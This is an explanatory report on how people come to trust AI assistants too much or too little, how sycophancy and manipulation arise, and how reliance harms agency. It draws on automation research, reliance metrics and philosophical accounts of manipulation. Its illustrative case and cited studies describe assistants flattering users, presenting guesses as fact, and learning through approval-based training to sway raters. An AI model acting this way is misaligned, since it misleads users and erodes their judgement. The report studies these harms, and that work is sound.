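# Misplaced trust, manipulation and loss of agency in people's dealings with AI systems

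## The three harms and how they are connected

An AI assistant is a computer program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. Much of the writing on AI risk is about what such systems might do to the world, or what criminals might do with them. Other research looks at how people can end up worse off from their own exchanges with these systems, even when nobody intends it. They may trust an answer more or less than it deserves, be steered by flattery or manipulation, or hand over so much of their thinking that they lose skills or stop acting on their own values.

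A quarrel at work can involve all three harms. An office worker argues with a colleague over a missed deadline, then describes the argument to an AI assistant and asks what is going on. The assistant replies that the colleague probably feels threatened by her and is shifting the blame, and it drafts a message for her to send. She finds the explanation convincing and sends the draft almost unchanged. A month later, after another disagreement, she opens the assistant before trying to write anything herself.

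The assistant knew only what she had typed about the colleague. Its account of his motives was a guess, but she treated it as fact, so her trust was misplaced. The guess also put her in the right. If the colleague had typed in his own version, the assistant might well have told him that the fault was hers. An assistant that sides with whoever is asking is flattering people, which researchers call sycophancy. The assistant in this case would have gone further, into manipulation, if it had played on her fear of losing her job. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. The last step affects her agency, her capacity to form her own judgements and act on them effectively, because working out what to say to a colleague partly means working out what she wants from him.

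Each harm can lead to the next. When an assistant takes a user's side in a quarrel, she has little reason to check its answer, so flattery sustains trust that the answer has not earned. That trust makes it natural to let the assistant judge her next quarrel too. If she stops forming her own view of a dispute, she has nothing to compare the assistant's view with, which makes her easier to flatter. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop of this kind. People who let AI systems do their thinking risk losing the skill and motivation to solve problems alone, and with them the ability to judge how far to trust the system. The paper's extreme case is a person whose self-worth depends on an AI companion's approval. However, it is a position paper that pieces the loop together from separate findings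 and does not track any group of people through it.

The sequence can also stop at any point. The assistant might ask how the colleague sees things. She might read the draft, dislike its tone and learn something from rewriting it. People have long asked for help with difficult letters, and doing so does not by itself reduce their agency.

People who report bad experiences with chatbots were often seeking advice. Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *From Lived Experience to Insight*, surveyed 283 people about times when a chatbot had affected them badly, and analysed 290 episodes. Getting advice was the most common purpose, at 55.9%, ahead of research and learning. About half of the episodes had interfered with daily activities. The researchers recruited only people who had lived with mental health problems and had already had a bad experience with a chatbot, so the figures describe bad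 episodes but don't measure how common they are.

### Trust and reliance

Research on automation distinguishes trust from reliance, although people treat them as the same thing in everyday speech. This distinction follows *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the second step and reliance is the last, so many other factors can affect whether someone who trusts a system relies on it.

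So trust and reliance do not always go together. A pilot may trust an autopilot and not use it because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. The office worker may doubt the assistant's draft and send it anyway because she has a meeting in five minutes. A survey of how much people trust AI therefore does not measure how much they rely on it.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Lee and See add two properties. Resolution is how sharply a person's trust distinguishes better from worse performance, so it is poor when a system's reliability varies widely but the person's trust hardly changes. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to particular functions. An assistant may be excellent at fixing the grammar of the message but have no way of knowing what an absent colleague feels. A user whose trust is specific would accept its grammar corrections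 but question its claims about the colleague's feelings.

Overreliance means following a system's output when it is wrong and one could have done better. Some definitions omit the second condition. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a literature review for Microsoft, says that overreliance occurs when users start accepting incorrect AI outputs. That condition matters because a person with no better option loses nothing by following a system that sometimes errs. Underreliance, the opposite failure, means rejecting or ignoring a correct output when one's own answer is worse. If the assistant had warned her that the message read like an accusation and she had sent it anyway, that would have been underreliance.

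Both definitions assume there is a right answer. There usually is one for a diagnosis or a line of code, at least in hindsight. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that life choices and ethical judgements have no such benchmark, which makes overreliance harder to detect there and possibly more consequential.

### What automation research had already found

These ideas come from factories, cockpits and ships. In the early 1980s engineers were handing control of industrial plants to computers and expected human operators to matter less. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that the operator's role could become more crucial. Designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

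People do both jobs badly, mostly for reasons other than lack of effort. Even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be no better than an inexperienced one. Operators are asked to take over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling, which takes more skill than normal running. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is in no position to check those decisions.

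Bainbridge also considered computers that only give advice, the arrangement closest to an AI assistant. An operator who follows advice reacts more slowly than one who works out the steps, and gets no practice in thinking. The first generation of supervisors relied on skills they had gained by running their plants by hand, which their successors would never have acquired. Her short paper draws on studies of plant operators and of vigilance, and reports no new experiment. Extending its argument from plant control to office messages is an analogy that needs its own evidence.

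In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the two opposite failures, and researchers still use their terms. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and to biased decisions. (In current writing on AI safety, "misuse" usually means deliberate harmful use by a bad actor.) Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, and false alarms are a common cause. When the danger is rare, even an accurate alarm can give mostly false warnings. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of normal hours. It will sound falsely about ten times for each real fault, and operators will learn to ignore it. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without regard to how this affects the people left working with the machine.

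People sometimes reject a machine for reasons other than misjudging it. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She connected this with how much skill matters to the people who have it, who want to know that they could take over.

Lee and See explained that when a system is too complex to understand fully, people cannot work out from its design when to depend on it, so they rely on trust instead. They can trust it too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See proposed designing systems so that people's trust matches what the systems can do. Simply raising trust would have made the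 Royal Majesty's case worse, because the crew already trusted the system too much.

### What language models change

A ship's navigation system has one job, but a language model, the kind of program behind an AI assistant, will produce fluent text on tax law, chest pain or a colleague's motives, and sound much the same on each. Ibrahim and colleagues write that this breadth can foster an illusion of universal competence. They cite research in which people struggled to predict how a model would do in one area from its successes and failures in another. In Lee and See's terms, specific trust becomes very hard to form, because the prose doesn't show where one function ends and the next begins.

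Wrong answers can also be hard to spot. Bainbridge urged that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is too late, but language models can state an invention as smoothly as a fact. Ibrahim and colleagues judged in 2025 that the models could not yet give reliable estimates of their own uncertainty. Their paper mentions lawyers who filed a court brief without realising that a model had made up six of the cases it cited. Better models make fewer such mistakes, which is a real gain, but their users then face the operator's problem of watching for something that rarely happens.

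Assistants also ask follow-up questions and use empathetic language, and people respond socially to machines even when the cues are much cruder. Lee and See describe research from the 1990s and early 2000s in which people took more readily to software whose personality resembled their own. Dominant users liked a program that told them "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred "Perhaps you should do this". The software's personality was fixed in that research, whereas a present-day assistant picks up the user's tone, vocabulary and version of events during a conversation, and some assistants keep notes from earlier conversations. This makes the help more useful, but it also means the advice partly reflects the person asking for it.

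Some of this adaptation comes from training. Developers first train a large neural network on a large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The resulting network can continue almost any text but isn't consistently helpful, so they train it further on example conversations. Raters then compare answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and developers train a second network, the preference model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. In the standard version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then shifts the assistant towards answers that score highly. Developers also use ratings by other AI models and, for mathematics and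 code, automatic checks of whether an answer is correct. No automatic check exists for advice about a quarrel, so the reward depends on someone's opinion of the answer. Since people tend to like agreement, training for approval can produce flattery.

### Where these harms sit among the risks of AI

The office worker suffered a direct interaction harm, meaning one that arises in the exchange with the system and affects the person using it. Two other kinds of harm could have affected her even if she had never used an assistant. A fraudster could have used a model to forge messages from her colleague, which would be harm from a third party's misuse. Her employer could have cut jobs because assistants now write the company's correspondence, which would be harm from a change in the economy.

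The boundaries between these harms are not sharp. A fraudster can exploit the trust a person places in a chatbot, and the harm can reach someone who never used the assistant, such as a colleague who receives a resulting message. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024), which drew on more than 1,500 documented incidents and issues, found direct and indirect effects harder to separate than one would expect.

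Risk classifications include these harms but don't group them together. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) combines earlier lists of AI risks into a database at MIT, which by its 2026 edition held 1,725 risks from 74 documents. One of its seven domains, human-computer interaction, has two subdomains. "Overreliance and unsafe use" includes emotional dependence, and "loss of human agency and autonomy" includes delegating key decisions and becoming "cognitively enfeebled". Manipulation has no subdomain of its own. It appears under fraud when a person does it and under dangerous capabilities when the concern is what a model could do. None of the 24 subdomain descriptions mentions flattery. The database also sorts risks by cause, attributing 42% of the coded risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. The remaining fifth includes both unclear cases and risks that arise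 from interactions between humans and AI systems. Slattery and colleagues remark that earlier classifications rarely developed a theory of such interactions.

Other bodies group these harms differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, treats risks to human autonomy as systemic, alongside effects on jobs. According to Computer Weekly, the risks it covers include weaker critical thinking and memory, and automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) puts autonomy under the same heading as cultural and individual flourishing and child safety.

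Experts are unsure how much weight to give these harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025 about the risks on the MIT list. When all of them chose the three risks that worried them most, overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth of 24. It ranked twentieth on expected severity, which was rated only by those with expertise in the given risk. The researchers suggest that people may worry more about risks outside their own field, or that the severity scale missed some of what concerned them. The scale reserved its top grade for harm on the order of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a harm made up of many small losses of judgement is hard to rate on it.

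Evidence on whether and how often these harms occur comes from several kinds of work. Some researchers test how readily models flatter or manipulate, without involving human participants. Others run experiments in which people accept or reject AI answers, take personal advice, argue with a persuasive chatbot, or lose access to the tool after learning with it. Companies and academics analyse records of real conversations, and surveys and workplace studies examine what happens to people who use these systems daily. The most serious outcomes appear mostly in case reports and lawsuits, where it is hardest to tell what the assistant caused.

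## How to measure whether reliance on AI is warranted

Whether people should follow an AI system's advice depends on how often the system is right and how well they would have done without it. A measure of calibration has to include both. The easiest things to record are how much people say they trust a system and how often they agree with it, but these don't measure either one.

### Trust scores and agreement rates

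Researchers often measure trust by asking people to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. They cannot tell from an average rating of five whether people trust the system too much or too little, because no point on the scale corresponds to a particular error rate. Each rating is also a single judgement about the whole system, whereas calibrated trust would vary with the task.

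Trust ratings predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), questionnaire scores correlated at 0.425 with following the AI's advice, so they accounted for about 18% of the variation. Ratings can also stay about the same when behaviour changes. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People who started with a wrong answer accepted the AI's correction 39% of the time when it explained its verdicts and 30% when it didn't, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Average trust was almost the same with explanations (4.40) as without (4.45).

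Agreement rates record behaviour, but they can hide misplaced reliance. Someone who agrees 80% of the time with an AI that is right 80% of the time could still be rejecting good answers and accepting bad ones. Researchers can deal with this by counting agreement separately for right and wrong advice, as they did in ten of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026). Even separate counts include cases where the person would have given the same answer without the AI, so agreement with wrong advice does not always mean that the AI misled them.

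### Asking for an answer before and after the advice

To find out what the advice changed, researchers need to know what the person thought beforehand. In the standard design a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review worked this way. Schemmer and colleagues use the two answers to calculate a pair of ratios:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases where the person was wrong and the AI right in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
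- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases where the person was right and the AI wrong in which the person held firm.

Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Only a person who can tell good advice from bad scores 1 on both.

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI's help. Alone, each of them would get 70 right, and the AI would get 80.

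| First answers | Cases | Ana right at the end | Ben right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both person and AI right | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Only the AI right | 22 | 18 | 12 |
| Only the person right | 12 | 3 | 10 |
| Neither right | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 79 | 80 |

Ana's and Ben's scores differ by one point, but they make opposite mistakes. Ana's relative AI reliance is 18/22, or 82%, and her relative self-reliance is 3/12, or 25%. She usually takes good advice, but she also often gives up right answers when the AI disagrees. Ben's figures are 55% and 83%, so he usually keeps his right answers but also keeps many wrong ones. Each would have scored 92 by choosing the right answer whenever they or the AI had it.

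Neither Ana nor Ben is more accurate than the AI working alone. To beat it, a person must gain more cases by rightly keeping their own answer than they lose by rejecting correct advice. Ana gains three and loses four, while Ben gains ten and loses ten. Ben's final answers match the AI's in 80 cases, the same number the AI got right, so his agreement rate looks ideal even though he rejected ten correct answers and gave the same wrong answer as the AI in ten others.

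Real experiments show the same kind of trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance. A single combined score would hide these opposite effects. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised such a score by two to four percentage points without making people any better at rejecting wrong advice.

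The table assumes that nobody changes an answer when the AI agrees with it. Schemmer and colleagues leave these cases out of their ratios because an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. But agreement can also do harm, for example by stopping someone from rechecking a mistake. The omission matters most when an assistant flatters users by repeating their own views, because this produces hardly any disagreements, and with none at all both ratios become zero divided by zero.

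Even with plenty of disagreement, the ratios can be based on few cases. Each participant in the hotel experiment judged 16 reviews, and the AI was right on half of them, so each of a participant's ratios would typically have been based on about four reviews. The ratios are therefore more informative about groups than about individuals.

### Following too often, or at the wrong times

Ana's low relative self-reliance could mean that she follows the AI too often, or that she follows it about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these possibilities. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. Ana and the AI disagree in 34 cases and she follows it in 27, a reliance level of 79%. Ben follows it in 14, or 41%.

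The framework compares four scores:

- The baseline, R₀, is the better of always following the AI and never following it, here 80.
- The benchmark, R, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information. If that information always reveals who is right, R is 92.
- The constrained benchmark, Rₘ, is the best score the ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
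- B is the real person's score.

The loss then splits into two parts:

Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI 27 times, as Ana did, would choose all 22 cases where it was right and five where it was wrong, and score 87. Ana falls 13 points short of the benchmark. She loses five points by following the AI too often and eight by following it in the wrong cases. The best possible score at Ben's rate is 84. He loses eight points by following the AI too rarely and four by following it in the wrong cases. Dividing these losses by the 12 points between baseline and benchmark gives Ana a reliance loss of 0.42 and a discrimination loss of 0.67. Ben's are 0.67 and 0.33.

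These numbers depend heavily on the benchmark. A score of 92 requires knowing in every case who is right, and often nobody could know that at the time. Suppose nothing in the 34 disputed questions shows who is right. The AI is right in 22 of them, so the best policy is to follow it every time, and Ana, who follows it 79% of the time, relies on it too little. Guo and colleagues count someone as overrelying only if that person follows the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker with the same information would. They had to estimate what that decision-maker could know. Nearly every case in their data was unique, so they calculated the benchmark with hindsight, which makes it an upper bound. They then checked their conclusions against a more cautious estimate that grouped similar cases.

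The distinction can change what a designer should do. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original paper had suggested that explanations didn't help because people relied on the AI too much. The participants followed the AI too often, but this only slightly reduced their performance. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. They needed help spotting doubtful answers, which a general warning to trust the AI less would not have given them.

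### Confidence in a model's answers

Calibration can also be measured without asking people to decide anything, by having them estimate how likely each of the AI's answers is to be right. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bin:

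ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a user has 90% confidence in 50 answers and 70% in another 50, and 40 in each group are right. Her average confidence equals the AI's accuracy of 80%, but her confidence is ten points too high for the first group and ten points too low for the second, so the error is 0.10.

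If she had said 80% every time, her calibration error would have been zero, but her confidence would not have distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well confidence makes that distinction. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, measuring both calibration and how well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUC). A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these can serve as its confidence, but users normally see only the text. The researchers showed 122 people answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or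 GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. People's estimates had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60 and were also less well calibrated. On the multiple-choice questions, people were mostly overconfident.

In a further experiment, longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Wording such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence, so the researchers simulated an assistant whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the responses where the two agreed. This brought people's confidence closer to the model's own, and also brought their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones closer to the model's. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become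 more accurate, probably because most of them knew too little about the subjects to do better than the model.

All three models are old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone used to a model that is usually right would look overconfident on such a set. The study is good evidence that fluent text can fail to convey the uncertainty in a model's probabilities, but it doesn't show how overconfident people are in everyday use.

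### When nobody answers first

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues note that people who have already thought about a question may be less inclined to accept wrong advice, but may also become attached to their first answer. Their own participants accepted few corrections, possibly for this reason. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, people who gave their own estimate first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. The standard design, in which people answer first, may therefore make them look more careful than they are when they see the advice first.

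Chatbot users often have no first answer to record. The office worker who opens her assistant before writing anything has no draft of her own to compare with the assistant's. She may keep its opening line, drop its claim about her colleague's motives and ask for a softer ending. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that it is then unclear what would count as accepting the advice.

One way to measure overreliance is to plant errors in the AI's output. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people a chatbot that included plausible falsehoods in its help with a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. They measured overreliance by how much of the false information remained in the finished work, and logged every click, scroll and paste. People who overrelied more tended to skip the instructions and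 paste in whole blocks of text, while those who overrelied less read the task first and edited what they pasted.

Planted errors can be used to measure overreliance on open-ended tasks, but they cannot reveal underreliance. The researchers told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that made it hard to finish the tasks without it, which partly explains how much overreliance they found.

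### When checking is costly

In the two-answer design, a person can only switch answers or keep their first one. Outside the laboratory they can also check, and *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) treats checking as a separate action with its own cost. If p is the chance that an answer is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer and c the cost of a check that always finds the error, checking is worthwhile when p × L is greater than c. With a 20% chance of a $50 loss, a check that takes $15 of someone's time isn't worthwhile. A person who skips it will sometimes follow wrong advice, and relative self-reliance will count that as a failure. Guo and colleagues' framework improves on this by scoring decisions by their payoffs, but its ideal decision-maker absorbs all the available information at no cost.

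Earlier experiments cited in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found that people rely on an AI more when its output is harder to check. Easier checking is not enough by itself, however. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), some participants who could consult other sources accepted the chatbot's answers anyway, and some "checked" an answer by asking the same chatbot again. Counting checks would therefore overstate how much care people took. The count would also not measure distrust, because *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) suggests that checking a chatbot may be a routine habit, unconnected to how much a person trusts it.

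### When there is no agreed right answer

Both ratios, both losses and the calibration error can be calculated only when the correct answers are known, and nobody has a correct answer for whether the office worker should confront her colleague. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging the outcome instead, so that people overrely when they rely on the model and don't get the result they wanted. This suits tasks with a clear goal. But good advice can turn out badly through bad luck, and the assistant may have influenced what the person wanted.

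Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, test the recommendation itself. They ask a model to choose between two options, then check whether its choice changes across four tests. They first repeat the question, then reorder the options or use equivalent wording, then add plausible details, and finally move to broader or related situations. A recommendation that changes in either of the first two tests has no warrant, in their terms. One that changes only when details are added has conditional warrant, meaning that the advice depends on facts the user hasn't supplied. In the office worker's case, the advice might change once the assistant learned that the colleague had been ill on the day of the deadline.

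Across 100 such choices, independent people also tended to agree on the recommendations that passed more tests. The association was positive for all seven models and statistically significant for six. But agreement among people does not prove that advice is good, and a model with a consistent bias could pass every test. The method also rates only the advice, not the person taking it, so it cannot show whether someone accepted a well-supported recommendation on its merits or because it flattered her.

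## When influence is manipulation and when dependence costs agency

The office worker's assistant may have been right about the quarrel, but how it convinced her still matters. If it pointed to something her colleague had written, it gave her a reason she could examine. Praise for her patience could also have won her over, but it would have worked just as well if the assistant's account had been wrong. Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins between these two cases, and their answers affect what researchers count as manipulation in experiments and what the law should forbid.

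### Three accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence: intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Some of these weaknesses are common to most people, such as the tendency to follow the crowd, and others are individual, such as a particular fear. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by asking what was affecting the decision. In one of the paper's examples, a psychiatrist's advertisement is unlikely to manipulate anyone if everyone who visits a health website sees it. Showing it only to people whom the advertiser suspects of having depression, at the hours when they probably feel worst, would be manipulative.

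The main difficulty for this account is that some manipulation isn't hidden. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) gives the case of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. The parent knows what is going on and may give in anyway. Guilt trips and peer pressure can be just as obvious. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who use such tactics are usually trying to hide them and failing. In their view, anyone who sees through a tactic can take it into account, so the attempt at manipulation hasn't succeeded. This reply suits a clumsy guilt trip better than nagging, which works without concealment.

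Noggle's own account concerns the target's mind. In a 1996 paper he argued that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards they can fail to meet. A belief fails if it is false, and an emotion fails if it doesn't suit the situation. Manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these standards, as Iago does when he feeds Othello's jealousy. Nagging is a problem for this version too, because the parent's beliefs and feelings may all be appropriate. In 2025 Noggle therefore widened the account to include another kind of mistake, acting against one's own better judgement, as when a parent buys the phone while still thinking it a bad idea. It is unclear whether pressure always works this way, since a parent might sensibly decide that some peace is worth the price of a phone.

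The two accounts can disagree about flattery. Suppose a user knows that her assistant flatters people, and understands how and why, but the praise still sways her. On the hidden-influence account, the praise no longer manipulates her. A brief warning would not be enough, because Susser and colleagues think people need to know who is influencing them, by what means and for what purpose. On Noggle's account, the praise still manipulates her if it leaves her with too high an opinion of her own side of the quarrel.

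El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, wrote a definition specifically for the output of AI systems. They call an output manipulative if it meets three conditions:

- It is likely to convince people to form, strengthen or change a behaviour, belief or preference.
- It does this by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
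- It is likely to undermine people's independence of mind or the quality of their decision-making.

Researchers can apply this definition to a transcript without settling what went on inside the model, because it requires neither intention nor concealment. It also covers strengthening an existing belief, so it can apply to flattery, which mostly confirms what people already think. The assistant's claim that the colleague felt threatened meets the second condition, because it presented a guess as a fact. The third condition is harder to judge, because a transcript may not show whether the user would otherwise have thought more carefully about the quarrel.

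Real exchanges often mix good reasons with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and also shames a client about his body. An appeal to emotion isn't necessarily manipulative, since a graphic warning about smoking can frighten people about a danger they have good reason to fear. Flattery isn't always manipulative either. El-Sayed and colleagues list it as a way to build trust and rapport, which can make people more receptive to both sound arguments and manipulation.

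### Persuasion, coercion, nudging and deception

Manipulation is easier to recognise next to other forms of influence. Suppose the assistant's developer wants the office worker to pay for a subscription.

| Form of influence | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives reasons that the person can assess | The assistant lists what the paid version adds and what it costs |
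| Coercion | Leaves only one acceptable option | The developer will delete her saved work unless she pays |
| Nudging | Changes how the options appear without removing any | The payment page opens with the yearly plan already selected |
| Deception | Plants a false belief | The assistant falsely claims that the free version closes tomorrow |
| Manipulation without deception | Exploits a weakness without planting a false belief | The assistant brings up the subscription just after she has said she fears losing her job |

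Rational persuasion and coercion are both done openly. A coerced person can still reason well, and gives in because the other options are worse. Deception is one form of manipulation, and it doesn't require a false statement. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that someone who wants to stop you from flying can tell you about real recent crashes.

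Nudges can be manipulative, but not all are. Susser and colleagues don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, because they help people think about what they are buying. They find it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates its customers by putting healthy food at eye level, because this works through a bias that customers don't notice, though they add that the benefit may justify it. Defenders of nudging reply that the cafeteria has to put something at eye level. An AI assistant likewise has to put something first in its answer. Noggle responds to these defenders in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a man on his way to a job interview can't avoid bumping into people in a crowded subway car, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

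### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires intention, and it is unclear whether a language model has intentions. Carroll and colleagues address this problem by separating four features used in definitions of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues look for such incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and checking whether a path from the system's action to its reward passes through the person. For an assistant that learns from ratings, one path could run from the answer, through the rater's mood, to the rating. The incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, because the system may never learn it in training. A model can also manipulate people without any incentive, by imitating manipulative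 characters from novels in its training data.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition does not depend on whether the system is conscious. One possible test is whether the system adapts. If flattery stopped winning approval and the assistant switched to making users feel guilty, that would suggest that the influence served a purpose, whereas a single manipulative sentence might be an accident. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent in this sense, but a definition of manipulation that ignores it may include accidents. Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a single definition of manipulation.

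Noggle's account has a similar problem if one removes the manipulator's intention from it. An assistant that gets a train time wrong causes a false belief, but few people would call that manipulation. The philosopher Michael Klenk avoids this problem by defining manipulation as careless influence. In his sense, manipulators aim to change what someone does or thinks without caring whether their method shows that person a good reason to change. This fits training on approval rather well, because an answer can earn a high score for praising the user as well as for being accurate. A wrong train time from a system built to inform people would not count as manipulation.

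Developers can act carelessly or intentionally, even if a machine can do neither. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that intent could be read as foreseeability of harm, as in the law of negligence. A developer who knows that training on ratings produces flattery can foresee some of the results. Klenk's chapter *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* focuses on the person being manipulated. It argues that technology can manipulate people whether or not it has intentions, because behaviour counts as manipulated when an injustice explains it. On these views an assistant without intentions can manipulate its users, whereas on the hidden-influence account it can do so only when someone deliberately uses it for that purpose.

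### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two ways influence can harm people. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, and outcome harm comes from what the person then believes or does. Rational persuasion can cause only outcome harm. For example, someone following good advice might give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

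Manipulation can cause process harm even when things turn out well. In one of Noggle's examples, Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. Many people would think Irving was right, but that an honest way to help would have been better. Susser and colleagues' explanation is that someone manipulated into better habits may be healthier but doesn't understand why they changed.

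Other philosophers doubt that manipulation always takes away people's autonomy. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that manipulation is part of valuable areas of life such as courtship. Klenk and Hancock argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test for a loss of autonomy rather than assume it. The objection is strongest when the manipulation fails. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) hold in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that attempts can harm people whether or not they work. But if a user notices an assistant's attempt to frighten her and ignores it, it is hard to name anything she has lost, even though she has been treated with disrespect.

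European law focuses on outcomes. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative practices only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. In the 2023 draft quoted by El-Sayed and colleagues, the clause covered subliminal and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques. The technique had to impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made and that caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the Act's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

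If the assistant had played on the office worker's fear of losing her job, and she had sent an angry message as a result, it might have met every condition except the last, significant harm, because a tense month at work is unlikely to count. Small harms can also add up without any one of them reaching the threshold. *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of a website whose design keeps people scrolling on an evening when they could have done the laundry. Over a lifetime, they can lose years this way.

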